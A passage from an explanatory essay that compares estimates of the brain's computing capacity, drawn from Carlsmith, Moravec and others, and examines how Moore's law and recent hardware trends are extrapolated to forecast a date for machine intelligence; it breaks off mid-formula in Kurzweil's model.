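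The limit is on bits erased, so it has to be converted to FLOP/s. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the answer erases about 8 bits. At that rate, the limit is roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s. A computer might still need more than this to match the brain, because it could take many digital operations to imitate a physical process that uses almost no energy in the brain. Landauer's principle also sets no minimum energy for operations that erase no information. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the limit.

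The brain probably operates far below this limit. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by these factors gives about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which is within Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method. This supports that range only loosely, because bits and FLOPs are different units.

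### Traffic between neurons

The research group AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how fast they move information. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a test in which a computer explores a large network by following the links, or edges, between points. For the brain, it counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge.

According to Carlsmith, AI Impacts estimated the brain's capacity at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). It multiplied the number of synapses (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴) by the number of spikes per second (0.1 to 2). In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. A computer with the brain's TEPS would therefore have between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

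The calculation is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because both count the same signals. It allows about 600 FLOPs for each signal instead of 1 to 100. That ratio comes from how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in computers, and the brain's balance could be very different. The method's advantage is that it measures communication, which often limits a computer more than arithmetic does. Carlsmith did not check the estimate and mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

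### Scaling up from vision

Newer models of the retina have raised estimates based on Moravec's method. His figure works out to 1,000 calculations per second for each fibre of the optic nerve. Two research teams have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends down these fibres. Carlsmith estimates that one network uses 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre and the other 10⁸. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

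The increase is partly because these networks reproduce the retina's actual output, whereas Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion. But the amount of computation also depends on choices that have little to do with the retina. One network requires 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre if it is used for 2,500 fibres at once, and about 200 times as much if it is used for only the ten or so in a typical experiment. Carlsmith therefore treats these results as weak evidence for a higher figure.

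He also considers the visual cortex, because programs can do at least one similar job. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95 percent of the time, roughly as often as a person does. It needs 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for ten images per second. If one part in 100,000 of the brain, or about a million neurons, does this job, the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain would need more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if fewer than 10,000 neurons did the same work as the classifier.

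Nobody knows the true share. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the first visual area of the monkey brain. The image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them, so much of the activity there evidently has other causes. People can also recognise far more than the thousand categories in the standard test, and they cope better with distorted pictures. Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

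### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows the factor by which each choice can change an estimate. The last column converts that factor into years, assuming that computing power doubles every two years.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Factor | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail in an emulation | Populations of neurons | Single molecules | 10²⁸ | 186 years |
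| Model of a neuron | Simple unit | Detailed biophysical model | 10¹¹ | 73 years |
| Computing done by the retina | 10⁹ per second | 10¹⁴ per second | 100,000 | 33 years |
| When to update synapses | When a spike arrives | Every millisecond | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 to 27 years |
| Firing rate | 0.1 per second | 100 per second | 1,000 | 20 years |
| Scaling from retina to brain | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20 years |
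| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 | 100 | 13 years |
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 7 years |

The level of detail in the model has by far the largest effect on these estimates, so better counts of neurons and synapses would do little to narrow the range. To settle how much detail is needed, researchers would have to show that a simplified model can do what a real neural circuit does, and they don't yet know what most circuits do.

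### Carlsmith's probabilities and the experts' disagreements

In Carlsmith's personal judgment, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

He finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement stronger than those to expect a higher one. One reason is that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons, so a program might be able to replace whole groups of cells with simpler models. Bostrom hoped for the same saving in computation, but warned that researchers might not learn how to simplify these groups until they had already built a complete artificial brain. The saving would then come too late to bring forward the first human-level machine.

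Carlsmith also tried the mechanistic method on a computer chip, and the result was as misleading as the transistor count for the CDC 6600. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed. Counting synapses and spikes could overestimate the brain's computing capacity in the same way.

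He consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary. Anthony Zador, for example, thought it would be enough to model neurons as adding up their inputs and firing at a threshold. Others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows that a model can leave it out. Larson doubted that such simple neurons would be enough and recommended planning for the most demanding case. Erik De Schutter said that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis.

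They also disagreed about particular mechanisms. Eric Jonas thought that active dendrites could add one to five orders of magnitude to the computation required by a simple neuron model. Barak Pearlmutter's best guess was that learning would double the total, while Blake Richards thought a factor of ten was reasonable. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

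Many of the experts said opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to be important or tractable. Carlsmith did not seek a representative sample, and he thought his selection had probably favoured people who expect the brain to need less computing.

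## Why operations per second do not put a brain and a computer on one scale

A benchmark counts the operations a computer carries out, while a brain estimate is the number of operations a computer would need to imitate the brain. That estimate changes with the unit, the kind of computer and the task. The two figures would measure different things even if neuroscientists agreed on how much of a neuron a model must copy.

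### Different units for the same work

A transistor's switching, an instruction and a FLOP are different amounts of work, so the CDC 6600 could match the brain by one count and be 300,000 times too slow by another. These counts can differ widely even within one machine. The clock of the IBM 7090, an early transistor computer, ticked about 460,000 times per second, but the machine executed only about 100,000 instructions per second, according to Slashdot's *A Quadrillion Mainframes on Your Lap*. A floating-point operation could take up to 15 ticks, so a program of only the slowest ones would have run at about 30,000 FLOP/s.

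Estimates of the brain's computing speed also use different units. Carlsmith lists one by Freitas (1996), who multiplied 10¹⁰ neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 signals per second to get 10¹⁴ bits per second. Freitas then grouped the bits into 64-bit words, as supercomputers do, to get about 10¹² FLOP/s. Merkle counted each signal as a whole operation. Under Merkle's rule, matching the brain in Freitas's estimate takes 64 times as much computing as under Freitas's own rule, which delays the forecast date by 12 years if computers double in speed every two years. Merkle's rule is easier to defend, because adding two 64-bit numbers does not do the work of 64 separate synapses.

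FLOPs also differ from one another, because arithmetic on long numbers takes more circuitry than arithmetic on short ones. The HPL benchmark requires 64-bit numbers. A newer benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do most of the work on a system of equations with shorter numbers and then correct the answer step by step (Dongarra and Luszczek, *HPL-MxP benchmark*, 2026). LineShine does 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on HPL and 7.9 × 10¹⁸ on HPL-MxP (TOP500, *June 2026*, 2026). El Capitan, the American supercomputer ranked second, does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ on HPL and 16.7 × 10¹⁸ on HPL-MxP (Tom's Hardware, *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer ending El Capitan's reign*). LineShine is therefore a fifth faster than El Capitan with long numbers but less than half as fast when short ones are allowed.

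Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by choosing one unit, stating its precision and using it for both the brain and the computer. Since 8-bit numbers are probably precise enough for synaptic weights, a computer's score on low-precision arithmetic is the closer match to the brain. El Capitan's two scores differ by a factor of nine, or about three doublings, so choosing the wrong score matters less than the uncertainty about neurons.

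### Reversing the comparison

Estimates of the brain's computing speed count the operations a computer would need to imitate a brain. The result is very different if a person imitates a computer. Moravec estimated in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that people who calculate by hand process about a digit per second. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions, or about 200 seconds. The CDC 6600 could do 2 million multiplications per second, so a person would need 400 million seconds, more than twelve years without a break, to do what the machine did in one second.

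If the brain runs at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 6600, at 3 million FLOP/s, would need about 330 million seconds, or ten and a half years, to imitate one second of brain activity, even if it had enough memory. The person and the machine are each hundreds of millions of times too slow to do the other's work. One number therefore can't measure the power of both, because whichever had the higher number would be faster at everything.

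The comparison also depends on the task. In 1873, William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several years of calculation by hand, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, used this contrast to argue that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. He rated it about equal to a person at chess and at proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. His estimates of the computer's ability relative to a person's therefore vary by a factor of 10¹² across tasks.

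Moravec did not think this made his estimate meaningless. The brain uses tens of billions of neurons very inefficiently when it does arithmetic, which is an unnatural task for it. A few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's calculator could add better and faster than a human mind. Moravec imagined a surgeon rewiring the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits that each did 100 calculations per second. That brain would do 10¹² calculations per second, a million times as many as early computers. This estimate favors the brain, because each circuit would have only about ten neurons. Ten neurons acting as simple logic gates could add one or two binary digits, but not two ten-digit numbers.

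Moravec's better defence is his definition of the ratings. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) rated each brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. Forecasters need the comparison only in this direction, because they are predicting when computers could replace people, not the reverse. But under this definition, "the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second" describes the computer needed to mimic a brain, and the tasks that are hardest for computers determine the number. A machine that only has to play chess or do arithmetic needs a separate, much lower estimate.

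### Serial and parallel work

Von Neumann estimated that nerve tissue was ten thousand times ahead of the same volume of computer parts, but he warned that the figure was not completely valid because it depended on many slow parts always being able to replace a few fast ones. Slow parts cannot do this when each step of a job needs the previous step's result.

Suppose a job is a chain of a million multiplications, each using the previous result. The 6600 takes one second. If a neuron could multiply and pass on the result in a thousandth of a second, a brain would take 17 minutes, because its other neurons could not speed up the chain. LineShine's 13.8 million cores cannot share the job either, so it runs only as fast as one core. If that core takes four clock ticks per multiplication, LineShine finishes about 400 times as fast as the 6600, although its HPL rating is 730 billion times as high.

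Few jobs are entirely serial, but a small serial part is enough to limit the gain from extra processors. If a fraction *s* of the work has to run in sequence, *N* processors can speed up the whole job by at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

By Amdahl's law, if 1 percent of the work is serial, even an unlimited number of processors cannot make the job more than 100 times as fast.

Forecasters mostly face the opposite problem, since the brain works in parallel and the computer may have to do the same work in sequence. This is possible, but von Neumann pointed out that it almost always takes more memory. For example, if two neurons excite each other and a program updates one and overwrites its old value, the other will respond to a signal that should not have arrived yet. The program therefore has to keep the old values until it has updated every neuron that uses them. Von Neumann expected artificial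 machines to need more memory than natural ones for this reason, and to have a very different logical structure.

His warning weakens his own factor of ten thousand more than it weakens a modern brain estimate, because a computer with millions of cores can divide up the brain's work much as the brain does, provided the cores can get the data they need in time.

### Memory and communication

If a computer's memory is too small, or data reach the processor too slowly, the circuits that do the arithmetic become, in Carlsmith's words, "some combination of useless and inefficiently idle". As he understood it, arithmetic speed is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling.

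HPL results don't show this problem because HPL reuses data heavily. It spends most of its time multiplying large blocks of numbers. Two *n* × *n* blocks contain 2*n*² numbers, but multiplying them takes about 2*n*³ operations, so the computer can use each number about *n* times after fetching it once. HPCG works with a grid of numbers that are mostly zeros. The computer fetches each nonzero entry, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and must then fetch the next. The figures in this table, from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), are in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

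| Computer | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Aurora, in the United States, is 2.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on the HPL benchmark, but Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast as Aurora on the HPCG benchmark. El Capitan runs at 1 percent of its HPL speed when it has to fetch new data for nearly every operation.

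A program that imitates neurons probably behaves more like HPCG. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program fetches that synapse's weight, uses it for perhaps one addition and moves on to a different synapse. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second to measure this kind of traffic. If HPCG is the better measure, a forecaster who relies on HPL overrates today's best machines about a hundredfold, which makes the predicted date 13 years too early at one doubling every two years.

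In a 2007 estimate that Carlsmith also lists, Fiala estimated that a program simulating a brain might have to move 256,000 terabytes per second, or 2.6 × 10¹⁷ bytes, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses updated every 10 milliseconds. Fiala allotted each synapse 128 bits, of which only eight describe its state. The rest identify the synapse and the two neurons it connects. A brain needs no such labels because its connections are physical, and it stores its weights at the synapses that use them.

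If HPCG requires about six bytes from memory per operation, LineShine moves roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second. That is half of Fiala's figure for the simulation, even though LineShine's HPL speed is about 2,200 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the program handled only the synapses where a spike has just arrived, an average of one spike per second would cut the traffic to about a hundredth, and LineShine could move fifty times as much data as it needed.

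Moravec and Bostrom reply that memory grows along with speed, but this addresses only the size of the memory, not how fast data can leave it. Moravec rates every animal and machine in his chart by operations per second and memory. Adding data traffic as a third measure would improve the chart, although a computer might then be ahead of the brain on one measure and behind on another. A careful forecaster would have to extrapolate separately when computers will match the brain on each measure, and use the latest date.

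Even then, a program's requirements are not fixed, because it can often use more of one resource to save another. For example, a computer can look up the product of any two 8-bit numbers in a table of 65,536 entries instead of multiplying them. In principle, a large enough table could replace any calculation. But if each of the optic nerve's million fibres is either on or off, a table of responses to a single glance would need 2 to the power of a million entries. Carlsmith rules out such extreme amounts of memory.

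### Brain size and ability

An African elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, and a sperm whale's weighs about eight kilograms, more than five times as much as a human's. If computing capacity is proportional to brain volume, as Moravec assumed, an elephant's brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a sperm whale's over 5 × 10¹⁴, compared with 10¹⁴ for a human's.

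An elephant's brain has more neurons than a human's, as well as more volume. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in one, three times the human total of about 86 billion. However, 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex was twice as heavy as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human's 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the number of neurons in the cortex explains human abilities.

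Whale neuron counts are evidence against that idea. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part that makes up most of the human cortex. That is more than twice the human figure. The two groups used different counting methods, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable, but a method would have to be wrong by more than a factor of two for humans to have more.

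Brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between people, either. Carlsmith cites a range of 1,017 to 2,021 grams for human brains. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

None of this changes a hardware forecast much. A fivefold difference in size equals 2.3 doublings, or less than five years at one doubling every two years, and forecasters claim only that a human brain's capacity is enough for human abilities. The animals matter more to the question of whether capacity leads to intelligence. If an elephant has as much computing capacity as a person and still cannot learn a human language, then its brain has the hardware but lacks the right organisation. Good had argued that anyone who could build a lizard's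 intelligence could build a baby's at greater expense. Elephants and whales suggest that the extra money might instead produce a very capable animal intelligence that still lacks human abilities.

### Does a brain perform a definite computation?

Some philosophers have doubted that there is any fact about which computation a physical object performs. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every program that takes no input and moves through a fixed series of states.

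Suppose the program alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. A rock is never in the same physical condition twice, because its atoms move and its surroundings affect it. Putnam would label all the conditions it passes through in odd minutes A, and all those in even minutes B. Under this description, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. Other groupings would make it run other programs. John Searle similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements would match the program's structure. If these arguments are right, a brain's operations per second depend on how an observer chooses to describe it.

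David Chalmers argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's grouping matches only what the rock happened to do. A computer running a program would also have followed it from a different state or with a different input, and nothing about the rock guarantees this. Chalmers also required the parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. A program that stores a thousand numbers needs a thousand separate places for them, which must affect one another as the program specifies. A rock or a wall almost certainly fails these tests for any complicated program.

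Chalmers's answer is convincing in the case of rocks, but it does not give the brain a single operation count, because one object can meet his conditions for several programs at once. A brain might carry out one computation at the level of spikes and a much larger one at the level of ion channels, and his conditions don't determine which matters for behaviour. Moravec's 1976 information measure had a related weakness, since it counted random changes as much as useful ones.

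Finding the right level is hard even when one is known to exist. Jonas and Kording (2017), whose experiment Carlsmith describes, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

Forecasters can avoid most of this dispute. Carlsmith's estimates require only that a computer can produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. They do not assume that the brain performs anything like FLOPs, or that it computes at all. Searle accepted that a computer could simulate the brain but denied that this would give it a mind, so Carlsmith leaves consciousness out of his definition of a task. Carlsmith's estimates do conflict with the view, held by the physicist Roger Penrose among others,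 that no ordinary computer could do everything a brain does. He notes this view and assumes that it is wrong.

### An amount that would be enough

Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge, but a builder can still work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, without knowing whether 50,000 would be enough. Similarly, a brain estimate can give an amount of computing that would be enough to do what the brain does, even if no number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain.

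This is a good answer to the reversed comparison and to Putnam and Searle, because it requires neither a common scale nor a true count of the brain's operations. The choice of unit also matters much less, as long as the unit suits the computer that will do the work. But it doesn't solve the problem of memory and communication. No number of FLOP/s is enough without them, so the estimate has to specify all three. The elephant is also a reminder that "enough hardware" means enough for the right program.

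A forecaster who wants more confidence that the amount of computing power is sufficient also has to use a higher figure, which is much less useful for choosing a date. Carlsmith was more than 90 percent confident that 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough, but getting there from his figure of 10¹⁵ takes twenty doublings, or 40 years at one every two years.

Knowing that some amount of computing power is sufficient also does not show how early machine intelligence could arrive. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a computer that does everything a brain can do would need nearly as much computing power as the brain is estimated to use, and could not come much before the forecast date. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. Without this claim, knowing that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough does not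 rule out that 10¹² FLOP/s would also be enough. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at the Sandia weapons laboratory in the United States, passed 10¹² FLOP/s in December 1996.

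## Extending Moore's law to a date for machine intelligence

Most forecasters take their growth rate from Moore's law, which describes the number of components per chip. They then convert that number into the operations per second of a whole, affordable machine, and how they do so can move the predicted date of machine intelligence by decades.

### What Moore predicted in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965, and his paper was mainly about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components. But a crowded chip is more likely to have a defect, and beyond some point the ruined chips cost more than the crowding saves. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest with 50 components on a chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970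 and 65,000 in 1975.

According to the Computer History Museum, Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

The paper also has a price forecast, which is less well known. Moore expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth by 1970. The cheapest design would then have twenty times as many components at a tenth of the cost each, so a whole chip would cost twice as much. On these figures, the number of components per chip doubles every 14 months, but the number per dollar doubles only every 18 months. A forecaster interested in price would therefore have needed a slower rate than the famous one, even in 1965. (Moravec later read the same tenfold fall every five years from the prices of transistors.)

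Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the number of components had indeed doubled about every year. He started from the first planar transistor in 1959, a flat device made on the surface of the silicon, and divided the 65,000-fold growth since then among its causes.

| Cause | Gain, 1959–1975 | What Moore expected next |
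|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 times | Growth at the same rate |
| Finer lines | 32 times | Growth at the same rate |
| Better design of circuits and devices | About 100 times | At most another factor of 4 |

Better design had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines. Designers had reduced the chip area taken up by wiring and by the gaps that isolate components, but one type of memory chip was already close to the maximum practical density. Moore therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures would support a slightly faster rate, since larger chips and finer lines together gave a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

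Moore's 1975 forecast has a better foundation than his 1965 one because he could say which source of growth was running out and roughly when. Simply extending the curve does not show a forecaster why or when growth will slow.

### From components to speed

A chip with twice as many components is not necessarily faster, but for about thirty years it usually was, because engineers fitted in more components by making them smaller, and smaller transistors switch faster.

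Moore had already considered whether so many components would overheat. In 1965 he wrote that a fast computer shrunk to the volume of its components would "glow brightly", but that a flat chip has a surface for cooling and its short connections need less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how a transistor's speed and power use change as it shrinks. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by a factor *k*, it takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on a chip. It also switches *k* times as fast. The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of *k*³. Even at the higher speed, each transistor uses 1/*k*² of the power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

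With *k* at about 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast. If the chip uses all the extra transistors, throughput rises 2.8 times with no increase in heat. The cost of a given area of silicon did not rise nearly as fast as throughput, so price-performance improved too. Dennard scaling let forecasters treat component counts, speed and price-performance as if they were one trend.

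Forecasters disagreed on how to convert growth in the number of transistors into growth in computing power. The popular figure of 18 months comes from the Intel executive David House, who combined growth in the number of transistors with growth in their speed. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that circuits run twice as fast each time the number of transistors doubles, which quadruples computing power every two years. The table assumes throughout that the number of components doubles every two years. Its last column applies the resulting growth rate in computing power to the 25 doublings between the CDC 6600, at 3 × 10⁶ FLOP/s in 1964, and a brain estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

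| Conversion | Gain in throughput every two years | Doubling time | Date for 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More components, no faster | 2 times | 2 years | 2014 |
| House | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 2001 |
| Dennard scaling, all transistors in use | 2.8 times | 1.33 years | 1997 |
| Kurzweil | 4 times | 1 year | 1989 |

Kurzweil's conversion overstates the gain in speed. When engineers halve a transistor's area, they shorten it by a factor of only 1.4, so by Dennard's rules it runs 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast. House came closest to what happened, since Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computing capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009.

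### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard's rules require the voltage to fall as transistors shrink. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off, and the leakage rises steeply as the voltage at which it switches on is lowered. By the mid-2000s, leakage wasted so much power that engineers could not lower the voltage much further. If the voltage stays the same, a transistor that is 1.4 times smaller and 1.4 times faster uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many in the same area doubles the heat.

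Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 clock cycles per second, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. Clock speeds had therefore doubled every 2.7 years on average. At that rate, processors would now run at about a trillion cycles per second. But Intel dropped its plans for a Pentium 4 that would run at 4 billion, and LineShine's cores run at less than half the speed of the 2004 chip.

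Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, and engineers used the additional ones to do more work at once by putting several processor cores on each chip. Graphics processors have thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers and share much of their control circuitry. AI chips add units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and they gain more throughput by using numbers with fewer bits.

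Parallel processing kept throughput growing, but work that has to run in sequence has sped up little since 2004. Extrapolating throughput beyond that year therefore assumes that machine intelligence can run in parallel, which is reasonable for a program that imitates neurons.

Growth from using shorter numbers is nearing its limit, as growth from design savings was when Moore wrote about it in 1975. Each time engineers halve the length of a number, a chip can do roughly twice as many operations. Going from 64 bits to 4 gives four doublings, and only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit.

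### How fast hardware is improving now

Several growth rates for computing hardware are in use, and the slowest has a doubling time more than five times as long as the fastest. The research organisation Epoch AI measures the first three in this table and publishes them in *Trends in AI* (2026). The last comes from the HPL speeds of Fugaku, which led the TOP500 list in late 2020, and LineShine.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
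|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2020–2026 | 1.3 times | About 2.5 years |

Of these measures, performance per dollar is the closest to what forecasters have wanted from Moore's law. To calculate it, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers used, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. The figures leave out the rest of the server.

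The doubling time of 1.7 years comes from only three years of data, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, so an analyst using data up to then would have reported that progress had nearly ended. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A longer comparison supports this figure. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, which over nine years is again a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per chip doubled every 14 months, so extrapolating from one flagship chip to the next without accounting for price gives a date that is much too early.

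The total computing power of chips sold grows faster than performance per dollar because customers are spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the number of Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore only about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter.

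Money matters even more for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 3.5 leaves a factor of 1.4, about the same as the improvement in performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, hardware progress accounts for less than a quarter of the growth, and higher spending for nearly all the rest.

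Spending cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, because a $1 billion training run would be followed five years later by one costing over $500 billion. There is still room for growth in the near term. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. But a forecaster who extrapolates the 5.2-month doubling has to say who will pay for it. Training compute is also a total, not a rate, so it cannot be compared directly with an estimate of the brain's operations per second.

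Supercomputer speed doubled 39 times in the 62 years from the CDC 6600 to LineShine, or once every 1.6 years, but growth has slowed to a doubling about every two and a half years since 2020. Part of the reason may be that HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, while the largest customers for new chips now want arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits.

### The date formula and its sensitivity

As in the calculation of Bostrom's dates, *M* is the machine's speed, *B* the brain estimate and *d* the doubling time:

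date = start year + *d* × log₂(*B*/*M*)

For the CDC 6600 and a brain estimate of 10¹⁴, *B*/*M* is 10¹⁴ / (3 × 10⁶), or 33 million, and its base-2 logarithm is 25. If speed doubles every 18 months, 25 doublings take 37.5 years, which gives a date of 2001. The table gives the dates for three brain estimates and three doubling times.

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | *d* = 1 year | *d* = 1.5 years | *d* = 2 years |
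|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 18.3 | 1982 | 1992 | 2001 |
| 10¹⁴ | 25.0 | 1989 | 2001 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁷ | 35.0 | 1999 | 2016 | 2034 |

A hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 6.6 doublings, which is 6.6 years if computer speed doubles every year and 13 years if it doubles every two. An equal error in the starting speed has the same effect. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, because the whole wait is proportional to it. If a forecaster uses 18 months and the true figure is two years, the wait is a third longer than forecast. This adds more than 17 years with the 10¹⁷ estimate and 12.5 years with the 10¹⁴ estimate, about as much as a 76-fold error in the brain estimate would add at a two-year doubling time.

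Errors in the growth rate matter less as computers approach the estimated speed of the brain. In 1964 the machines were 25 doublings short of 10¹⁴, so the choice between a doubling time of 12 months and one of 18 changed the forecast by more than 12 years. When Bostrom made his calculation in the late 1990s, they were six doublings short, and the same choice changed his date by three years. An error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast by the same number of doublings whenever the forecast is made. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s covers 13 doublings, so for recent forecasts the brain estimate is the larger source of uncertainty.

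The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time changes, the forecaster has to add up the doublings period by period until they reach log₂(*B*/*M*). With Moravec's doubling times of two years through the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s, computers gain 8 doublings from 1964 to 1980 and another 6.7 by 1990. The remaining 10.3 take until 2000, close to the date given by a constant doubling time of 18 months.

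For a forecast based on price, *M* is the budget multiplied by the operations per second that a dollar buys. A budget a thousand times larger has the same effect as ten doublings, which makes the forecast date 17 years earlier at the present rate. A date for "affordable" hardware therefore means little unless the forecaster states the budget.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil thought a constant doubling time was too cautious. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The line curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

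Moore's law could not explain growth that began decades before there were chips. Kurzweil saw integrated circuits as the fifth "paradigm" in a series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because the products of one stage help create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones.

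He expressed this in a small model. *V* is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* is the amount spent on computing:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

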